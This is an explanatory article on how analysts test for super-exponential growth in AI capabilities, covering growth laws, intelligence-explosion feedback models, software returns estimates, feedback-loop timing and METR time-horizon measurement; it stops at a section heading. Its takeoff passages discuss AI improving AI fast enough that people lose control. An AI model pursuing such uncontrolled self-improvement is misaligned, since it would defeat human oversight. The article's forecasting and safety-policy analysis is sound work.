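# Testing for super-exponential growth in AI capabilities, and what null results establish

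## Growth laws, capability measures and takeoff: the basic ideas

To test for super-exponential growth in AI capabilities, an analyst fits a curve of steady growth and one or more curves of accelerating growth to the scores of AI models released over several years, then checks which curve comes closest to the scores or best predicts later ones. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, a quantity might double in eight months, then in six, then in even less time. According to an argument from the 1960s, machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress, and several later writers have turned that argument into equations that produce super-exponential growth.

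Analysts disagree about what similar data show. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the best-known series of scores, published by the evaluation organisation METR, and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. They aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and offered no rigorous forecast of their own. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, one of them METR's. Figures from late 2026, some given below, also point to a speed-up.

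### Four growth laws

A growth law is a formula for how a quantity changes over time. Under linear growth, the quantity gains the same amount each period. Under exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor each period, so its doubling time stays constant. In each row of the table below, the quantity starts at 1 in month 0 and reaches 2 in month 8.

| Growth law | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 | On a logarithmic plot |
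|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (gains 1 every 8 months) | month 24 | month 56 | month 120 | flattens |
| Exponential (doubling times 8, 8, 8, 8) | month 16 | month 24 | month 32 | straight line |
| Super-exponential (doubling times 8, 6, 4.8, 4) | month 14 | month 18.8 | month 22.8 | bends upward |
| Hyperbolic (doubling times 8, 4, 2, 1) | month 12 | month 14 | month 15 | bends upward, vertical at month 16 |

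A logarithmic plot gives every doubling the same height on the vertical axis, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, whose slope shows the number of doublings per month. An upward bend means that the doublings are coming faster.

The last two rows are both super-exponential, but only the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at a finite date. In that row each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on never adds up to more than 16. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit in before month 16, when the quantity would reach infinity. Such growth is called singular, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. In the row above, the doubling times also shrink towards zero (the *n*th doubling takes 24/(*n* + 2) months), but more slowly, and their sum has no upper limit. The quantity therefore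 eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation most common in economic models of AI progress cannot produce this middle case, so readers of that literature can easily take "super-exponential" and "hyperbolic" for the same thing.

The doubling times also have to keep shrinking. If they fell from 8 to 6 to 4.8 and then stayed there, the curve would bend for a while and then settle into a steeper exponential. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a capability to become infinite; the claim is only that a hyperbola might describe a substantial part of the rise before another influence takes over. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that frictions would normally slow such growth long before the critical date and turn it into an S-curve. They also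 note that people now use "the Singularity" for any very rapid rise in AI, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity.

### Why anyone looks for it

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

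Good did not commit himself to an equation. In an earlier version, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. An "explosive" development in science would follow, defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares the speed of development with that of past science, so steady exponential growth would satisfy it if the doubling time were short enough. Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion, in 1985, of hyperbolic growth from AI that improves itself.

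The shape of the growth curve matters because people extend it to make forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many AI tests on one common scale, found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, and extended that line to about 4.4 units in October 2028. It also noted that progress might fall below the line if growth in computing power slows, or rise above it if AI starts to speed up AI research. If growth is super-exponential, a straight-line forecast will be too low, and the error will be larger for dates further ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

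Companies have started to write growth rates into their safety rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's own work is a plausible cause. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress over the preceding year at about double the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the threshold compares two speeds, a company could cross it by moving from one steady growth rate to a faster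 one, without super-exponential growth before or after the change.

### Three stand-ins for capability

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so every test uses a numerical proxy. Most of the data come from three proxies.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes in early 2025.

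The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is one that has been through only the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year across OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

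The last of these proxies, loss, has moved quickly from research tool to policy proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures so that developers could base shared safety standards on them. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The other proxies have problems too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

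### What "no acceleration found" can mean

A null hypothesis is the assumption a statistician keeps until the data become hard to reconcile with it. In this field, it is steady growth, meaning a straight line on the chosen scale. What that line represents depends on the scale. For the ECI, it means a fixed number of points a year. For time horizons, analysts usually take the logarithm first, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. An "exponential" curve that Epoch AI fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon is therefore a double exponential in hours, which is extremely fast growth.

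A null result is a test result that does not favor super-exponential growth over the simpler law. People use the term for at least three findings of very different strength.

Often a null result means only that the analyst failed to reject steady growth. For one of Epoch AI's four measures, a single straight line fitted best. That measure was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on such tasks may really have been steady, since developers had not aimed their recent training at them. But the index covered only about a year of models from before the reasoning models, and Epoch AI warned that the comparison had little statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is there. When power is low, an analyst should expect a straight line to fit best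 whether or not growth has sped up.

Rejecting a particular super-exponential law, such as a hyperbola, takes more, because the data must lie far enough from the curve that chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Even then, the result applies only to the curve tested. Ruling out growth with the doubling times 8, 4, 2, 1 in the table does not rule out growth with doubling times 8, 6, 4.8, 4, which also outpaces every exponential.

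The most useful finding would be a bound on the acceleration. Showing that a doubling time of eight months had shortened by no more than half a month over two years, for example, would exclude both super-exponential rows of the table and any other law that accelerates as much over those two years, including laws nobody had tried to fit. It would not rule out acceleration in the third year. Such bounds require long, precise series, and AI data are mostly short and noisy.

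The opposite mistake is to treat every rejection of steady growth as a finding of super-exponential growth. Across the three measures that sped up, the best fit Epoch AI found was two straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Such a shift in the slope or level of a fitted line at some date is called a trend break. Each line on its own represents steady growth. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the data did not establish whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

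### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far above it. Proposed timescales range from months to decades. A takeoff is catastrophic if capability rises too fast or too far for people to keep control, and the results are disastrous. This definition depends on people's ability to keep control and doesn't specify a growth law.

Faster progress now and a takeoff later are separate claims, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, he shifted strongly towards the view that AI would soon automate AI research completely. He updated only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. Continued acceleration depends on whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to speed up with a fixed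 supply of computing power, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

Fast progress may be enough for disaster even if growth is not super-exponential. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else about the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace. If capability had been doubling every eight months, it would now double about every 24 days, which would appear on a logarithmic plot as a steeper straight line. An analyst who tested only data from after the change would correctly find no super-exponential growth. Meanwhile, safety research, deliberation inside companies and the public's understanding might all lag behind. Conversely, growth may be super-exponential for a year or two and then plateau at a level that people can manage.

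A null result can therefore be correct even if a catastrophic takeoff happens in the same year. The open question is whether, and by how much, anyone should change their estimate of the likelihood of such a takeoff when a test fails to reject steady growth, rejects one accelerating growth law, or puts a bound on the acceleration.

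## How feedback produces exponential, super-exponential or singular growth

Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research mostly reduce to one equation, in which the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = *kA^r*, *A* is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, *k* sets the pace and the exponent *r* sets the strength of the feedback. When *r* is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress. When *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and when *r* is 2, doubling capability quadruples it.

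Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r − 1). As *A* increases, this rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1 and rises if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1 that factor is 1, so growth is exponential. With r = 0.5 it is about 1.41, so the doublings take longer and longer and *A* grows only as the square of time. With r = 2 it is 0.5, which produces the hyperbolic sequence of doubling times 8, 4, 2, 1.

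Every exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, because doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. From a starting level A₀, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is

A(t) = [A₀^(1 − r) − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

If *r* is above 1, the bracket falls to zero and *A* becomes infinite at the date t* = A₀^(1 − r) / ((r − 1)k).

A small excess over 1 is enough, though its effect takes a while to show. The three curves in the next table all start at 1 with the same growth rate. The unit of time is the initial doubling time, which is how long a doubling would take at the starting rate.

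| Initial doubling times elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 64 | 216 |
| 9 | 17 | 512 | about 17,600 |
| 12 | 27 | 4,096 | about 55 million |
| 14.4 | 36 | about 22,000 | infinite |

After three initial doubling times, the hyperbola is less than a third higher than the exponential, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. After twelve, it is more than 13,000 times as high as the exponential.

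Economists have been wary of exponents above 1. Sandberg (2009) observed in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that published growth models usually use equations that rule out explosions. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that only r = 1 is plausible for knowledge, because a higher exponent makes knowledge infinite at some future date and a lower one means it began from nothing at some past date. Sandberg found this unconvincing, since a model can be useful without holding for all time.

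### Where the exponent comes from

The usual derivation of *r* borrows from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In that theory, technology improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, captures duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make only twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, captures the way ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". The larger β is, the more each advance raises the difficulty of the next.

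With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so *A* grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population has too.

The picture changes if AI does the research. As Ord reconstructs the step, recent papers let *A* stand for the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips, *C*, can run, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

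dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With *C* held constant, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. So *r* exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers an advance makes possible outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one. For λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* falls to 0.8.

This is a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on its own intelligence.

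The substitution is much older than these papers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a computing cost that halved every four years, and assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, machines included. If a constant yearly budget buys ever cheaper machine researchers, the size of the community, *c*, follows

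dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where *R* is the budget and *a* a constant. The squared term produces a singularity for any positive budget. Suppose that a year's spending, at the initial prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The equation then reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5, so a hundredfold cut in spending delays the explosion less than fivefold. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but still thought at least a hundredfold growth likely within the 11 years. Kremer's later model of world population has the same structure, with people in place of machines.

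### Estimates for AI software

Analysts usually estimate the ratio λ/β rather than λ and β separately. This ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Much of the literature also calls it *r*, so to avoid confusion, "returns ratio" below always means λ/β. The returns ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent 1 + λ − β does, so either can be used to determine whether growth accelerates.

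A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the returns ratio. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the returns ratio is about 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

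For real software, Forethought drew on estimates by Epoch AI. The best estimate, for computer vision, has a central value of 1.4 and a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central values for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for new capabilities and for gains made after the main training run. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing, because all the historical data come from years when rising computing power let researchers run more experiments and pick the easy ideas at each new scale. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range leaves open whether growth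 would accelerate.

Later estimates have shifted the central values slightly but have not closed that gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges include values above and below 1, and describes the measures of research input and output as very imperfect.

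Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple single-equation model attributes all progress to thinking and none to experiments. If experiments need a lot of computing power, and better software does little to reduce that need, the model overstates the case for an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion requires AI labour to be able to replace research computing power fairly easily. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

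Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the step L = CA because it implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could match any brilliant researcher. In the alternative model, research consists of many complementary tasks, of which AI can do only some. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for those tasks, while greater capability lets AI do new ones. Each has its own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency grows, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability grows, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli puts the efficiency ratio at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability ratio at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would do more to settle whether both ratios exceed 1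 than knowing everything else in the model.

These figures describe what would happen if automation went far enough. For today's partly automated research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies the returns ratio by two more factors: how much capability responds to better algorithms, and how much research effort responds to greater capability. The product has to exceed 1. By a rough calculation, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to be worth about 15% more research effort, and the last two years of progress suggest that it is worth less. There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort responds to capability.

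Even a precise estimate of the returns ratio would not determine how fast an explosion would be. A ratio of 1.4 is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0.71, which give an exponent of 1.29, and with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, which give 1.14. From the same starting growth rate, the first curve reaches infinity after about five initial doubling times and the second after about ten. Software can also improve quickly when the ratio is below 1. In Forethought's example with a ratio of 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year even though progress is slowing.

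### Between exponential and singular

In all of these models, growth that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed early on how abrupt the change from exponential growth to a singularity is. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models computers that produce the knowledge needed to build faster computers. Growth was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge, but a singularity appeared when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. He could not work out what happened between these two cases.

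Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that when dx/dt = x^p, any exponent p even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, which comes later as p approaches 1. Multiplying x by a logarithmic term instead, as in dx/dt = x(1 + log x), gives slower growth, a "vastly fast double exponential" that stays finite at every date.

Ord generalises this by dropping the power law. He writes dA/dt = f(A), where *f* can be any function that stays positive along the way. For growth to be super-exponential, f(A)/A must rise beyond every limit as *A* does. For growth to be singular, the whole climb must take a finite time. At level *A* the speed is f(A), so a tiny gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up all the tiny gains gives the date of the singularity:

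t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

*A* reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite, and never reaches it otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Kendiukhov (2020) had earlier stated the same integral in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*.

For f(A) = A log A, the integral is log(log A), which has no upper limit but rises very slowly. Starting from about 2.7, *A* passes 10^100 after 5.4 units of time and 10^1000 after 7.7, but it remains finite at all times. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* is a double exponential, which is super-exponential but not singular. The table compares this with other choices of *f*, omitting constants.

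| f(A) | Shape of A(t) | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A log A log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | no |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A^1.1 | 1/(t* − t)^10 | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

Singular growth need not be hyperbolic. If A grows at the rate A(log A)², it rises faster than any hyperbola as it nears the singularity. If it grows at the rate e^A, it rises more slowly than any hyperbola there, but still becomes infinite in finite time. A singularity also need not involve a drastic change. The average time between a system's failures, for example, can go to infinity because the system stops making mistakes.

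On this smooth model, only a narrow range of *f* gives growth between exponential and singular. Ord suggests that the factors *A* and log *A* could have different sources, for instance if *A* counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that the value of a network of *n* users is proportional to *n* log *n*, applied that form to the growth of knowledge and got a double exponential. He preferred it to a power law because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Those limits are a good reason to expect any curve to stop somewhere, but a weak reason to choose the logarithm, since a hyperbola that ends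 early also avoids infinity. Ord concedes that any duplicated effort or fishing out could easily push growth out of this range.

Still, because this zone exists, a rising growth rate need not lead to a singularity. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the growth rate keeps gaining ten percentage points a month, *A* rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but not singular. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before t*. If it doubled from 10% to 20% a month in one month, the hyperbola would reach t* one month later, and the third reading would be infinite instead of 30%. Few real series are clean enough for this comparison, and Ord doubts that any finite stretch of data can distinguish the two kinds of growth without strong assumptions about *f*.

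Random shocks make it even harder to tell these kinds of growth apart. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with noise that increased with capability. Without noise, the curve exploded after 25 periods. With noise, it exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in some runs it did not explode within the 200 periods simulated. When the noise was strong, hyperbolic growth also looked exponential. Exponential growth can likewise look hyperbolic for a while during a run of positive shocks, contrary to Kendiukhov's claim that this mistake cannot happen.

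### Loops that take time

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so even the slightest gain in *A* immediately speeds up progress. But AI research works in steps. A better pretraining method, for example, doesn't improve the research workforce until a new model has been pretrained with it. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the feedback howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart.

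The generation time is the time taken to go round the feedback loop once. Let Aₙ be capability after *n* loops, and let each loop add f(Aₙ). If every loop takes equally long, a singularity is impossible whatever *f* is, because only finitely many loops fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, with f(A) = A² and a starting capability of 1, the differential equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at time 1. If each loop instead takes one unit of time, *A* has only reached 2 by then, and its next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is double-exponential. With loops of equal length, *f* doesn't need to be finely tuned to produce super-exponential growth without a singularity, because any *f* that eventually outgrows every multiple of *A* will do so.

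A singularity becomes possible again if the loops get shorter. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* grows without bound as the loops accumulate. He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many stages in a finite time.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops are complete by any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make *A* infinite. If *A* has a ceiling, it stays finite however many loops are completed. If the generation times have a finite sum and *A* has no ceiling, all the loops finish within that total time, and *A* passes every finite level before it ends.

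Feedback can produce a singularity even if the gain from each loop stays constant. If successive loops last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, and each adds 1 to *A*, then *A* becomes infinite at the end of the first year. In a smooth model, a steeper curve could come from larger gains or shorter loops, and the equation is the same either way. When each loop has a duration, only shortening the loops can produce a singularity.

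Ord illustrates the sharpness of the theorem with two extreme cases. In one, the *n*th loop lasts 1/n and multiplies *A* by 2^A. The loop times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the other, the *n*th loop lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to *A*. These times sum to about 100.6, so there is a singularity at that point. The first process still grows far faster for most of that time. Starting from 1, it reaches a number with 620 digits by time 2.1, while the second has gained only about 69 by time 50 and looks much like a straight line for most of its course.

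The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which curve fitters usually measure. With a fixed generation time and double-exponential gains, the average doubling time falls towards zero because each generation contains more doublings than the last. Those doublings all arrive at the end of the generation, and the next ones arrive a full generation later. A shrinking doubling time can therefore establish super-exponential growth but not singular growth.

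Forethought describes how generation times could fall towards zero. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to make the system larger. If developers repeat this often enough, training runs approach zero length. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Chan and colleagues note that the main training run can now take three months or more, and that developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after that run. They found no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

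Ord expects a floor on how short feedback loops can get. An AI system can already rewrite the software scaffold it runs in within seconds, but a scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and improvements to it should run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Each of these might get much faster without getting arbitrarily fast. This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, because any floor rules one out, but it leaves open how low the floor is and therefore how fast progress could become.

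### Four phases

If generation time has a floor and each loop multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects a trajectory in four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential in shape.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
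4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends over into a plateau.

As a made-up example, suppose that each loop multiplies capability by 1.5 and takes six months while humans do the research. Capability then doubles about every ten months. If each loop instead takes 10% less time than the last, then after 17 loops, just under 50 months in, capability has risen almost a thousandfold and a loop takes one month. The points recorded at the end of each loop lie exactly on a hyperbola that reaches infinity at month 60. But if loops can't get shorter than one month, growth is exponential from then on, with capability doubling every 1.7 months and reaching about 57,000 times its initial level at month 60. A hyperbola fitted at month 50 would therefore match the past data exactly but wrongly predict infinite capability ten months later.

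Ord expects the growth rate to climb more slowly towards the end of his second phase, so a clean super-exponential curve would fit only the earlier part. The third phase depends on his assumption that each loop raises capability by a fixed percentage. If each loop adds a fixed amount instead, capability grows linearly once the generation time stops falling. He considers the fixed-percentage assumption quite plausible but has no data to support it.

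Growth could plateau at very different levels. Ord lists the limits of intelligence itself, available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks and training data, and adds that growth might stall before any of these because of flaws in the AI system that started it. He models a ceiling by subtracting from f(A) a second term that is negligible at first but catches up with f(A) at some high level. The second term would be practically undetectable in early data.

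Because so much depends on the length of the loop, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

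## How AI capability is measured, and how the scale changes the growth law

The feedback equations describe a quantity *A* that nobody can observe, so analysts use time horizons, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and log-perplexities instead. Each of these measures requires choosing which tasks or texts to use and how to turn the results into a number. Some of those choices only move all the numbers up or down together, but others can turn steady growth into accelerating growth, or the reverse.

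### Building a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a range of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours, whereas the arithmetic mean would be two and a half.

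An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To those results the analysts fit a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit gives each model its own *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Success falls more steeply with task length when β is larger.

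For a model with *h* = 110 minutes and β = 0.86, the curve gives an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note by Alexander Barry, gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this is h(1/4)^(1/β), or 22 minutes for this model. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

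The 80% horizon depends partly on how a model performs on very long tasks. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that two fitted numbers cannot describe the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. If the model above improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter. If the new fit has *h* at 150 minutes and β at 0.6, the 80% horizon drops from 22 minutes to 15, even though the model has not got worse at any task.

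To find a trend, analysts plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date. They fit *h* without using the dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the result. But the mix of tasks does affect the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, for largely the same models. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

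METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. This is a problem for tests of acceleration, because the long tasks most influence the horizons of the newest models, where a recent speed-up would show first.

### Errors in the human timings

METR's curve treats the length of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), drops that assumption. It accounts for the uncertainty in task length that arises when only a few people attempted a task, when some attempts failed, or when no human completed it, and includes that uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the trend.

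Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less robust. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, as expected if the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. The confidence intervals widened by 14%.

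Multiplying every human time by the same factor does not change the growth trend. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours become 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours. On a logarithmic plot the whole line moves up and keeps its slope, so a test for super-exponential growth gives the same result.

An error in estimated task lengths distorts the measured growth rate if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, which would arise if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks. Because they work quickly, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the measured doubling time too long. If the bias grew smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of task length, the trend would still be a straight line, but with the wrong slope. If it set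 in suddenly, for example at four hours, it would add a bend unrelated to AI capability. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

"Human time" also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues looked at fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour time horizon is therefore best read as two hours for a skilled newcomer to the project.

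### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

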